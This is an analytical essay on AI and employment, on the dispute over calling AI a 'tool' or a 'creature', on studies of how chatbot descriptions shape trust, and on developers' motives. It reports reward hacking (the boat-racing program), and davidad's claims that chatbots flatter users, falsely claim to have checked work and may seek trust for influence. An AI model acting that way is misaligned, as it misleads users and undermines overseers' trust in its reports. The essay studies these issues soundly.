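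The Yale Budget Lab studied the whole American workforce using the government's monthly household survey. It found no significant AI-related change up to March 2026 in the mix of occupations or in how long people in exposed jobs stayed unemployed (Fortune). This is compatible with the Stanford figures, because people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce and could fare badly without moving the national totals much.

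Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, argued in February 2026 that it was hard to find cases where language models had taken over many jobs by 2025. At best, he thought, companies were cutting jobs because they expected AI to do the work later. Altman has said that some companies engage in "AI washing", blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Workers laid off this way don't lose their jobs to AI or to a person using it.

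### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whether AI can do complete pieces of work. Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animations, game development and architectural designs. People then judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

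In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, roughly twice the scores it listed for two other strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 21% each.

A score of 2.5% was good evidence for the claim that AI does not do whole jobs alone, but a score of 41.3% is much weaker evidence. The claim may still be true of most jobs, because a job involves more than completing projects. Each project in the index comes with a written brief and the files it needs, while a freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with them when they change their minds. The agent also failed to match the professional on nearly six projects in ten, and a client who can't tell which ones may prefer to pay a person.

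The index is more worrying for freelancers than for employees, because freelancers sell projects. The "person using AI" who takes a freelance animator's work may be another animator who uses it well, as the slogan warns. It may also be the client, who has never animated anything but no longer needs to hire an animator. Learning to use AI would help the freelancer compete with other animators, but it wouldn't help much if clients can do the work themselves.

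Lakhani's later research points to a similar problem inside companies. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which he co-wrote, found that individuals working with AI could do as well as two-person teams working without it, according to a Microsoft article on his view that AI is becoming a teammate instead of a tool. A company could respond to this result by forming better teams or by employing one person where it had employed two, and the experiment can't show which it will do.

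### "I said 'tasks'"

Not all executives reassured workers after 2023. Mustafa Suleyman, now at Microsoft, said at Davos in 2024 that AI models were "fundamentally labor-replacing tools". Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. In early 2026 Suleyman told the Financial Times that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most tasks done by lawyers, accountants and others who work at a computer.

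The tone changed around the spring of 2026. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* traces the change through several of the same people. "I said 'tasks'," Suleyman told The Verge, adding that automating parts of a role doesn't necessarily eliminate the role. He had said tasks, though Fortune's Angelo and others had reported it as a forecast about jobs. But a lawyer who heard that AI would fully automate most of a lawyer's tasks could reasonably worry about the job.

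Altman said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (Small, 2026) reported that he changed his mind when he let AI answer his emails and Slack messages and realised how much he valued contact with real people. He has also written on X that OpenAI wants to "augment and elevate" people, not build "entities to replace them" (Neowin, *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*).

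Huang's position changed least. He repeated the slogan in May 2025 (Fortune (2025)), and again in April 2026, when he said it was most likely that "most people will lose their job to somebody who uses AI". He presumably meant most of the people who lose their jobs, since the literal wording predicts that most people will lose theirs. His remedy was to "make sure that everybody uses AI". If all ten workers at the parking firm use AI, two of them lose their jobs unless more drivers appeal.

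In May, Altman was relieved that jobs had not yet disappeared. As recently as February, he had expected the effect of AI doing jobs to become "palpable" over the next few years. The Stanford figures on young workers came out three months after he said he had been wrong, and Claude Fable 5.2's score on freelance projects came out three months after that.

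## Tool or creature: the dispute over the words, and their effect on people

People who know the technology well have argued since 2023 about whether "tool" is the right word for AI, and some have defended it for reasons that had little to do with reassuring the public.

### Lanier and the people in the data

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, has worked at Microsoft since 2006 but speaks for himself. In April 2023 The New Yorker published his essay *There Is No A.I.* In an interview with UnHerd about the essay, he called systems like GPT "giant mash-ups of human creations". A chatbot can write a decent condolence letter because many people have written them. Lanier thinks that anyone who sees the letter as the work of a new intelligence overlooks those people and gives up some practical advantages.

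When a bot gets "really weird with people", as Sydney did, Lanier wants the explanation to identify the human material it was imitating, perhaps a soap opera or some fan fiction. Developers could then turn off the influence of data from malicious or incompetent sources, he suggested in a piece for the University of Southern California's Annenberg school. People who think of AI as a creature instead look for the right way to persuade it not to harm them, he wrote, which is how people in old stories get into trouble with genies.

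Lanier (2023), in *Oy, AI*, compared two ways of combining the work of many writers. The layout of a page of the Talmud shows who made each comment, while Wikipedia generally hides its contributors and presents a single, impersonal view. Chatbots hide contributors as Wikipedia does, and Lanier saw "no reason to hide the people". He also thinks people whose work is in the data lose credit and money. He wants "data dignity", an economy that pays those whose work mattered most to a valuable output.

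Lanier's last worry is about responsibility. His example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-correction software played a part in two crashes that killed hundreds of people. He blames the way Boeing sold the aircraft, withheld information about it and trained people to use it. He expects something similar to become more likely if companies release a chatbot as "a creature instead of a tool" and tell people they can trust it and date it.

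UnHerd's interviewer asked Lanier whether calling AI a tool was just a comforting way to talk. Lanier replied that the "mystical version" was what let people avoid responsibility, since they only have to sit there and express awe. He also said that people could use the technology to destroy themselves. Lanier therefore used "tool" to make demands of developers and regulators, while Altman used it mostly to reassure everyone else.

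In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", nearly the same wording as in Lanier's essay (quoted in GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*). Altman did not get the phrase from the published essay, because he had already used it on Lex Fridman's podcast in March. It is unclear which of them said it first. Lanier told UnHerd that Altman "really liked" the essay and said he mostly agreed with it.

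Altman can't have agreed with all of Lanier's argument. In his written replies to senators, he compared training a model to a person learning a language. Lanier objected to exactly this kind of description, which treats the model as a learner and leaves out the people who wrote its training text.

Lanier's proposal is weak in practice because nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, where Lanier works, has conceded this.

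Some academics also favoured the word "tool", using it to criticise the industry. *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023) pointed out that we don't speak of carpenter-hammer collaboration and argued that industry, universities and the media all gain from setting AI apart from other tools.

### Clark's creature

Jack Clark was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech at a conference in Berkeley, Clark (2025) recalled being a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. When he turned on the light, he saw that they were clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, we turn on the light and find "true creatures", while some people spend a great deal of money to convince us that AI is just a tool.

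As evidence, he noted that Anthropic's newest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of "situational awareness", meaning it sometimes behaved as though it knew it was an AI system. He added that developers grow these systems more than they design them, and can't fully explain the results. AI tools were already writing some of the code for their successors, and he could not rule out that a later system would want a say in its own design.

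Clark also described a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for a high score. The boat went round in circles hitting the same high-score barrel, crashing into walls and setting itself on fire, instead of finishing the race. He saw no difference between the boat and a language model trained to score well on some confusing measure of helpfulness.

The boat is a good example of how hard it is to specify what you want, but it doesn't much resemble a creature. It was a program with a badly chosen goal, and Lanier could reasonably have called it a tool. Clark's evidence mostly shows that AI systems are hard to predict, which Altman had admitted to Fridman while calling GPT-4 a tool. Clark offered his audience a choice between "a real and mysterious creature" and "a simple and predictable machine", which leaves out complicated machines that surprise their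 makers.

Clark partly concedes this. In a preamble to the published speech, he wrote that his argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are sentient, and that their strange behaviour might come from "some odd larping", or role-playing, of a person. So "creature" in his speech is more advice about how seriously to take AI than a claim about what AI is.

### Whether tools lie

David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher known as davidad, argued in a 2026 podcast, the Center for Humane Technology's *Have We Trained AI to Lie to Itself*, that companies do damage by training a model to act like a tool. In his account, OpenAI trains its models to present themselves as tools without opinions or preferences, while Anthropic trains Claude to be a good person. He thinks a model as capable as GPT-5.2 must have developed opinions. If so, training it to deny them teaches it to lie. He expects the habit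 to spread to other subjects and make the model less trustworthy.

The argument depends on the claim that the models have opinions to hide. Davidad's evidence comes from his own conversations with chatbots. In late 2024, new models began to work out from his questions that he was probably an alignment researcher, and then to steer the conversation towards their own curiosity and "genuine care". He could think of three explanations: the models were trying to keep him talking, they were seeking people's trust to gain influence, or they were sincere. He admitted that there was "no smoking gun" to distinguish sincerity from very good acting.

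If behaviour can't settle whether GPT-5.2's denials are lies, it can't settle whether Claude's talk of care is honest either. A company that trains a model without feelings to describe its feelings is also training it to say false things. Davidad's claim that honesty about inner states spreads to other subjects is easier to test. Researchers could, for example, compare how often each model falsely claims to have tested a program, but he didn't do so.

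His warning to users doesn't depend on any of this. He said many people come to AI expecting something like a calculator. But "tools don't lie to you, but creatures do". A chatbot whose users can press a thumbs-down button has learned to win approval, and may tell people that their ideas are brilliant or that it has checked work when it hasn't. He advised treating it like a stranger on the internet. A broken thermometer can also mislead people, but not by flattering them, so someone who thinks of a chatbot as an instrument may not watch for flattery.

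Davidad also said that a tool can't refuse an unethical order. This is too strong, since some cars won't start for a driver who fails a breath test, and ChatGPT was refusing to explain bomb-making while Altman was calling it a tool. But the car can refuse only for the reason its designers had in mind. Recognising a harmful request nobody anticipated takes something closer to judgment, so his argument is stronger for systems that can do this.

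One can accept Davidad's advice about training and still reject "creature" as advice for the public. A company might train a model to have values and describe itself honestly, while people keep using it as a tool for research and drafting, not as a substitute for friends. Schools can teach children that chatbots flatter users and make things up without teaching them that a chatbot is somebody. Davidad's own view is close to this. He opposes rights for AI systems, and he said that people who feel they have a long relationship with a chatbot are really dealing with a series of short-lived ones, each reading notes left by the last.

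Users meet whatever character the company has trained, and Tristan Harris, one of the hosts, called the choice of character a double bind. A model trained to deny any inner states may be deceptive, while one trained to acknowledge them may be more honest but leave people attached to it and convinced that it is conscious.

### Facts and fears

| | The mistake to avoid | What would follow from it | What has to be true |
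|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier | Seeing a new intelligence | People trust it and forget who is responsible | Models recombine human work and hold no ideas |
| Clark | Seeing a simple machine | People fail to prepare | Makers can't fully explain or predict their models |
| Davidad | Expecting a tool's honesty | Models that lie, and users who believe them | Models have opinions that training can hide |

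Lanier and davidad disagree about a fact. Lanier said that GPT programs "don't actually represent ideas", and davidad said it was impossible for GPT-5.2 to lack opinions. Lanier's account was more complete in 2023 than it is now. Davidad pointed out that developers have since trained models heavily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and he thinks the models began to acquire something of their own then. A model that learns by trial and error can pick up habits that no person wrote down, as the boat did. This doesn't mean the model has opinions, but "made of people" no longer describes all of the model.

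Lanier and Clark disagree much less about facts than their vocabulary suggests. Both think the technology could be disastrous, and neither bases his argument on whether machines are conscious. Both fear that people will become passive, Lanier because of awe and Clark because of comfort. They may both be right, but about different people. A lonely teenager attached to a companion chatbot needs Lanier's warning more, while an official deciding whether to test new models needs Clark's.

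### Telling people what a chatbot is

All of them assume that the choice of words changes how people behave. Researchers have tested this since 2023, but no study has used a remark by an executive.

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes an experiment in which Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot for about 30 minutes. Beforehand, they told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about the user, and a third that it would try to deceive them. The chatbots were the same in all three groups. Afterwards, 88% of those told it was caring believed this, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. People who expected a caring chatbot also rated its advice more highly.

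The descriptions were partly self-fulfilling. People who expected kindness wrote more warmly, and the chatbot replied more warmly. Scientific American reported that this feedback loop was absent among the half of participants who talked to ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, rather than a version of GPT-3. This is a good argument for Altman's advice not to see GPT-4 as a creature, because a language model's replies tend to match what the user expects.

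It is unclear how far the 79% figure supports the word "tool". "No motives" is close to what Altman was saying, but every group heard some description, so nobody knows how many people would have reached the same view unprompted. Most people also rejected the unfriendly description after half an hour with the chatbot. Liu's explanation was that a warning to be suspicious mostly leads people to form their own opinion. If that is right, what the chatbot says matters a good deal.

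Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested the effect of describing language models as tools. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without expertise in AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video explained how language models work as machines, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as potential companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

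| Average rating, 1 to 7 | After the companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physical, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the ratings by about a third of a point overall and half a point for thinking and feeling. The result held when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, and when they repeated the study with new participants nine months later. The tool and machine videos did not change beliefs about minds. One reason may be that people who saw no video already gave low ratings, at least for emotions, which left little room to lower them.

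People who saw the tool video did trust the models' output more than people who saw the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). They were also more confident than people who saw no video that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39 against 4.70). So presenting models as tools may make people feel more in control, whether or not they are. Altman told senators he worried that users would stop checking as the models became more reliable, GeekWire reported.

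In August 2025 Chen and colleagues tested behaviour by giving 604 new participants eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from an invented AI system called Theta. Some answers were wrong, and some contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that people can dive at a sunken city and then that diving there is banned. The participants chose the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had seen made no significant difference. Only the machine video reduced agreement with Theta's self-contradictory answers, to 57% compared with 62% for all participants together.

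This is weak evidence against Clark's view that people who see a machine will lower their guard. In this experiment they became slightly more guarded. The machine video explained how a model produces text, whereas the tool video explained what a model is good for. A short account of how chatbots work may protect people better than calling them by either word, at least when the stakes are as low as in a quiz.

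### What Americans compared AI to

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like...". They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023, the month of Altman's testimony, and August 2024, and collected 11,790 usable metaphors.

Researchers measured how human each metaphor made AI sound by using a language model to judge whether "he" or "she" fitted the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counted as describing it in human terms. The share of such metaphors rose by 34% over the period. A separate measure of warmth rose by 41%, and perceived competence fell by 8%, although the models were improving.

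The two most common comparisons for AI were a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, and a brain, each used by about 10% of people. The share comparing AI to a tool showed no statistically significant trend. Comparisons to a friend, a teacher or an assistant became more common, while comparisons to a computer or a search engine became rarer.

The public therefore moved away from the executives' description in the months after they offered it. The description may still have had an effect, because people might have moved further without it, and the study can't show what caused the change. The measure also slightly overstates the shift, since a person who calls AI an assistant may not think it has a mind. The word "assistant" became more common after Anthropic had called Claude an "AI assistant" at its launch and Microsoft had named its product Copilot. People may have picked up the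 companies' product language more readily than the language of their testimony.

Cheng and colleagues found that people who described AI as warm or competent trusted it more and were more willing to use it. They recommended that companies encourage people to think of AI as a tool and not as a genie or a god.

### One sentence against a product

A 2026 study suggests why such a recommendation is hard to follow with words alone. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues) reports on more than 2,000 exchanges between 115 people and chatbots that differed in warmth, competence and empathy. A chatbot's warmth and its apparent understanding of the user's feelings predicted how human it seemed, but its competence did not. A company can therefore make a chatbot seem more like a person by changing its manner, without making it more capable.

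In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants chose personality traits for a chatbot and then described their experience with it. They often treated it as a human partner, and even those who mainly thought of it as a tool, the label Altman recommended, reported a sense of collaboration.

The product itself can repeat the message, but this has a drawback for its maker. *CompanionSim* (2026) had Americans rate simulated companion chatbots, and found that people liked a chatbot less and had less confidence in it when it pointed out that it was an AI. The statement does not appear to have made the chatbot seem less human.

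Using language models can also correct people's beliefs about them. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, among people who had seen the companion or tool video, those who had worked through Theta's answers rated language models' cognitive abilities lower than those who had not yet done so. But Theta only answered quiz questions, and it was designed to answer some of them badly. In *CompanionSim*, frequent AI users found the chatbots more human-like and trusted them more, though they may have felt this way before they used AI often.

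Someone who chats with an AI for ten minutes a day spends about 60 hours a year talking to it. It writes in the first person, apologises and asks how they are feeling. Altman's sentence takes about three seconds to say, and most users never heard it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a video making the same point did not reduce how much of a mind people attributed to a language model, even a few minutes later. One sentence from an executive is very unlikely to outweigh the effect of using the product on the public.

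The sentence was more likely to influence the few people who were deciding what to do about the companies. Altman also used it at a dinner with members of Congress, according to CNN (2023). Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes Silicon Valley, repeated it to the network, along with the line about tasks and jobs, and said that Altman's most helpful contribution had been "ramping down the hype". But Khanna was only one guest, and Altman's demonstration of ChatGPT that evening may also have influenced him.

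## Why developers spoke this way

After Altman's dinner with members of Congress, Ro Khanna believed that Altman had helped to reduce the hype. Altman may have wanted that result, or he may simply have been describing his product. Developers could have had several purposes in calling chatbots tools, and we can't tell which from their words alone.

### What counts as evidence of a purpose

Altman told Lex Fridman that it was dangerous to see a creature in a tool, and he worried that people would rely on the tool for things it could not do. Stated reasons like these may be incomplete, because people tend to leave out the less flattering ones.

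The question a speaker was answering also matters. When Altman told ABC News that GPT-4 was in human control, the subject was AI plotting world domination, and almost any executive would have said something similar. In the Senate, Richard Blumenthal asked Altman for his biggest nightmare, and Altman volunteered that GPT-4 was a tool and not a creature. The Senate remark is better evidence that he had a message to get across, because nobody had asked him about that.

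A company's interest in making a claim is easy to identify but also easy to overrate. It is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show that the company disbelieves it. The effect of a claim doesn't prove why someone made it either. A doctor who tells a patient that a lump is harmless will calm the patient, but may have said so only because the lump is harmless.

If executives who only wanted to sell subscriptions were as likely to call ChatGPT a tool as those who sincerely thought it was one, hearing an executive say so would not help us tell the two apart. Evidence that we would expect under one explanation but not the others is more useful.

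| Possible main reason | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| They believed it | The same description in private, and from people with nothing to sell |
| They didn't want people to treat chatbots as persons | Products designed not to seem like persons |
| They wanted to calm the public | Fewer warnings as alarm grew |
| They wanted favourable rules | The word in arguments about law, and a new word when their legal aims changed |
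| They wanted to sell the product | The word in marketing, and a new word when the product changed |

A speaker can have several of these reasons at once, and Microsoft's marketing staff need not have had the same ones as Altman.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case made public many internal emails and texts, the obvious place to look for what people believed. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, but warned that the latest batch was a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

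Private messages are also written with an audience in mind. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2023 Altman texted Musk, "You're my hero," and thanked him for his help, before telling him how much his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised for the hurt but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Altman may have been sincere, but he also wanted something from Musk.

Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported in May that Musk had lost. Reports on the case so far don't appear to show an executive choosing the word "tool" for its effect on the public. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because the case was about OpenAI's structure and money, and Musk's lawyers had little reason to look for memos about word choice.

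### Did they believe it?

The best private evidence that developers believed what they said comes from Microsoft. In early 2018 Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientist, told colleagues he had suggested to OpenAI that they collaborate on "extending human intellect with AI — versus beating humans", but had not sensed much interest. OpenAI was then training AI to beat professionals at the video game Dota 2. Horvitz suspected that the project partly served Musk's wish to show why people should worry about AI, according to GeekWire.

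Horvitz had no chatbot to sell or frightened public to reassure, so his email suggests that some people at Microsoft sincerely thought of AI as something that should help people do their work. But he was describing a goal, and people can want AI to be a helpful tool without knowing whether it will be.

For Altman, the evidence is mostly what he told journalists. In *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a profile in The Atlantic, he recalled fearing as a younger man that people would build something that far surpassed them, went off to colonise the universe and left them the solar system. The interviewer asked whether he meant as a nature reserve. "Exactly," he said. "And that now strikes me as so naive." He seems to have once imagined AI as a creature and then changed his mind, but this was a public statement, made in a period when he was also warning about human extinction.

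"Tool" was an ordinary enough word for AI that executives could have thought of it without a public relations plan. People with nothing to gain have used it too. When Cheng and colleagues asked Americans what AI was like, a tool was one of the two most common answers. Making Science Public (2025), a blog about the language of science, recalled sorting the AI metaphors in circulation in August 2024 and needing a category for tools.

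The most developed case for seeing AI as a tool, from people without a model to sell, is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They do have a reputation for scepticism to protect, having written a book criticising exaggerated claims about AI. By "normal" they mean that AI is not like a separate species, and they count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal too. In a passage reproduced in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of".

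Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A new AI method changes little until companies build reliable products on it and people reorganise their work around those products. Factories took decades to get much out of electricity.
2. During that time, people decide which tasks to hand over and how closely to supervise them.
3. Supervision can rely on familiar methods, such as limiting what a system can reach, monitoring it and keeping a way to stop it. It does not require a system with perfect goals.
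4. So people can stay in control without drastic new policies, and more and more human work will consist of specifying and overseeing what AI does.

The critic rejects parts of the quoted passage. The second step is the most open to doubt, because companies in a race may hand over tasks before learning to supervise them.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that an informed person can call AI a tool without owning shares in an AI company. But Altman could not have relied on their argument. They think AI is a tool because they doubt that superintelligence will arrive and escape control in the way many people fear. Altman thought it could arrive within ten years, and his company said it did not know how to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say only that people "can and should" remain in control, which they would have to work to achieve, whereas Altman told ABC that GPT-4 was already in human control.

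### The New Yorker's investigation

On 6 April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on interviews with more than 100 people connected with him, memos compiled by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked there. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the reporters' description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". According to Tech Brew, one of Sutskever's memos begins with a list, headed by "Lying", of what he saw as Altman's consistent patterns of behaviour.

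The allegation most relevant to control is that in late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model, presumably GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. If the allegation is true, some of the people responsible for overseeing Altman had the wrong information about GPT-4's safety review a few months before he told ABC's viewers that the model was very much in human control.

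A similar allegation came up in Musk's case. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked by a lawyer whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former board member, were among the witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

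These remain allegations, and several of the people who made them have interests of their own. Sutskever, Amodei and Murati all run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, as Musk does. Farrow also found that rivals were spreading damaging claims about Altman's private life, and he could find no evidence for them. Toner and McCauley don't run competing laboratories, so rivalry is less likely to explain their accounts, although they had voted to dismiss Altman.

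In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that Altman had acknowledged some difficulties of this kind and traced them to his dislike of conflict and his wish to please people. Altman also defended some of his changes of position as responses to changing circumstances. Marantz said the memos showed a pattern of many small cases rather than a single decisive piece of evidence.

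Farrow concluded that Altman tends to tell different groups things that make each group feel he shares its concerns, and that these things possibly conflict. But Farrow did not think Altman was a villain, and said he "often believes what he is saying in the moment". If this is right, Altman could have believed GPT-4 was a tool and also been saying what his listeners wanted to hear.

Altman's public statements from 2023 loosely fit this account. He told ABC's viewers that GPT-4 was in human control, and told Fridman's more technical audience that nobody knew how to align a super-powerful system. But most speakers adjust their emphasis to their audience, and Altman did so in public, where anybody could compare the two interviews. The allegations are about what he told colleagues in private, and none concerns the phrase "a tool, not a creature".

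### Fear of attachment

Altman's most clearly stated reason was that people should not treat chatbots as persons. People outside the industry shared this worry. In his March 2023 essay on chatbots, Eisikovits described elderly people in Japan who become attached to care robots, sometimes seeing them as their children, although the robots neither look nor talk like people. A chatbot that talks well would make such attachments far more likely.

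Altman gave a good reason on Fridman's podcast, in a conversation about pronouns, where no legislation was at stake. ChatGPT's behaviour in 2023 was partly consistent with that reason. It spoke in the first person and apologised, but it also readily told users that it was an AI language model without feelings.

OpenAI's later products fit much less well. Eisikovits had warned that people might fall in love with chatbots, as a lonely man does with his computer's operating system in the film "Her". In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could talk, laugh and flirt, and Altman posted a single word on X, "her". The actress Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the operating system, complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers. OpenAI denied imitating her and stopped using the voice.

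This suggests that the company cared less about avoiding attachment than about making an appealing product. Altman's concern in 2023 could still have been sincere, because he may have later changed his mind or thought that users now understood what they were talking to.

### Calming an alarmed public

Many people were frightened of AI in May 2023. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults, taken from 9 to 15 May and ending the day before Altman testified, 61% said AI could threaten the future of humanity and 22% disagreed. For several years, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

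| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |

Concern rose by 14 percentage points during the eight months in which executives offered most of their reassurances. The reassurances did not prevent this rise, but executives may still have meant them to calm people, since such attempts often fail. Some of the concern was also about issues such as jobs and privacy, which the word "tool" could hardly address.

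Altman came close to stating this purpose himself after the Senate hearing, when he suggested to reporters anxious about self-aware AI that it was better to think of the technology as a "tool."

But calming people does not seem to have been Altman's main aim. That same spring he said that OpenAI was a little scared of its own product, told senators that the technology could go "quite wrong", and signed a statement comparing AI with nuclear war. Marantz thinks that fear was part of how Altman had built the company. In his account, Altman won over AI researchers, many of whom were frightened, by telling them that he was as scared as they were, and won over a public tired of boastful technology executives by asking for regulation because his product was so dangerous.

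The two messages can work together if the fear is about future AI and the calm is about the product on sale. A listener who accepted both would conclude that ChatGPT is safe to use and that its makers are the right people to handle whatever comes next. That conclusion would have suited OpenAI very well, but this is the only evidence that anyone planned it.

OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised may be a better test of how seriously the company took its own warnings. Five people familiar with the team's work supported Jan Leike's complaints about the shortage, according to Fortune. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware, compared with the 20% OpenAI had promised.

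OpenAI may have been sincere when it made the promise it later broke. In early 2023 it was so short of computing power that it was turning new users away. But when it had to choose how to use its chips, research on controlling superintelligence apparently came well behind other things. Altman admitted to The New Yorker that he was out of tune with much of traditional AI safety. He said OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects", Tech Brew reported.

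### Favourable rules

Companies have long cared about which words regulators use for them. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas recalled that social media platforms resisted the label "media company" and preferred "technology company". A media company may be responsible for what it publishes, so the label can affect which rules apply to a business.

Maas collected 55 comparisons that people had used for AI and asked what each one draws to a policymaker's attention. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will ask whether it is reliable and well engineered. Someone who thinks of it as an autonomous system will ask how independent it is and who is accountable when it acts. A comparison with an animal raises the question of who is responsible for something that acts partly by itself. So an official who thinks of AI as a tool may never ask whether it could act without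 being told to.

According to Maas, such comparisons influence a technology at five stages: which inventions people attempt, which harms researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, which policies are proposed, and how legislators and courts treat the technology. His example for invention is the Soviet Union, where the authorities attacked cybernetics in the early 1950s. Soviet philosophers rejected comparisons between people and machines, and scientists came to see computers as "tools to think with" instead of thinking machines. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. The philosophers had ideological reasons and no product to sell, so people can have quite different motives for describing computers as tools.

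Maas also warned against expecting too much of a metaphor. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Even in the virus group, most people favoured law and order.

Some developers did use "tool" to argue for rules that suited them. Christina Montgomery of IBM went directly from calling AI "just a tool" to arguing for regulating its uses, and Altman told senators that "tool users" shared responsibility with OpenAI. In Brussels, OpenAI had argued that risk came from how people used its model, although TIME's documents don't show that the word "tool" was part of its strategy. In these cases the purpose is clear from the argument.

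Altman is less likely to have chosen "a tool, not a creature" for its legal advantages, since strict liability covers defective tools. A lawyer seeking legal protection would probably have chosen "speech", as Character.AI's lawyers did.

Altman kept calling his products tools even as what he wanted from the government changed. Biden administration officials told Farrow and Marantz that he often visited the White House to urge heavier regulation, and that he complained the president's executive order on AI did not go far enough. These accounts support his public testimony to the Senate. Sceptics might reply that licences benefit a company that can afford them, because they keep smaller rivals out.

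After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Altman joined the new administration's push to build data centres. Farrow now calls him "no regulation guy", a description he thought Altman would dispute. Yet Altman made much the same argument about AI to Tucker Carlson in September 2025 as he had to ABC in March 2023. If he had used it mainly to win a particular kind of law, he would probably have changed it when he changed his mind about the law.

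### Selling to people who would have to use it

OpenAI and Microsoft were under heavy pressure to make money from AI by early 2023. In notes from the time, Murati recorded that OpenAI's most-cited goal for 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft wanted to see that revenue before investing up to $10 billion more, according to GeekWire. In January 2023 Satya Nadella texted Altman to ask when ChatGPT would have a paid version, and said that sooner was best. OpenAI launched one on 1 February for $20 a month. At that price, making $100 million a year would take about 417,000 subscribers, roughly 7% of the 6 million people then using ChatGPT every day.

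Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft was aiming for a $92 billion return, based on the company's planning documents from early 2023. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by then, so its target was about seven times its money.

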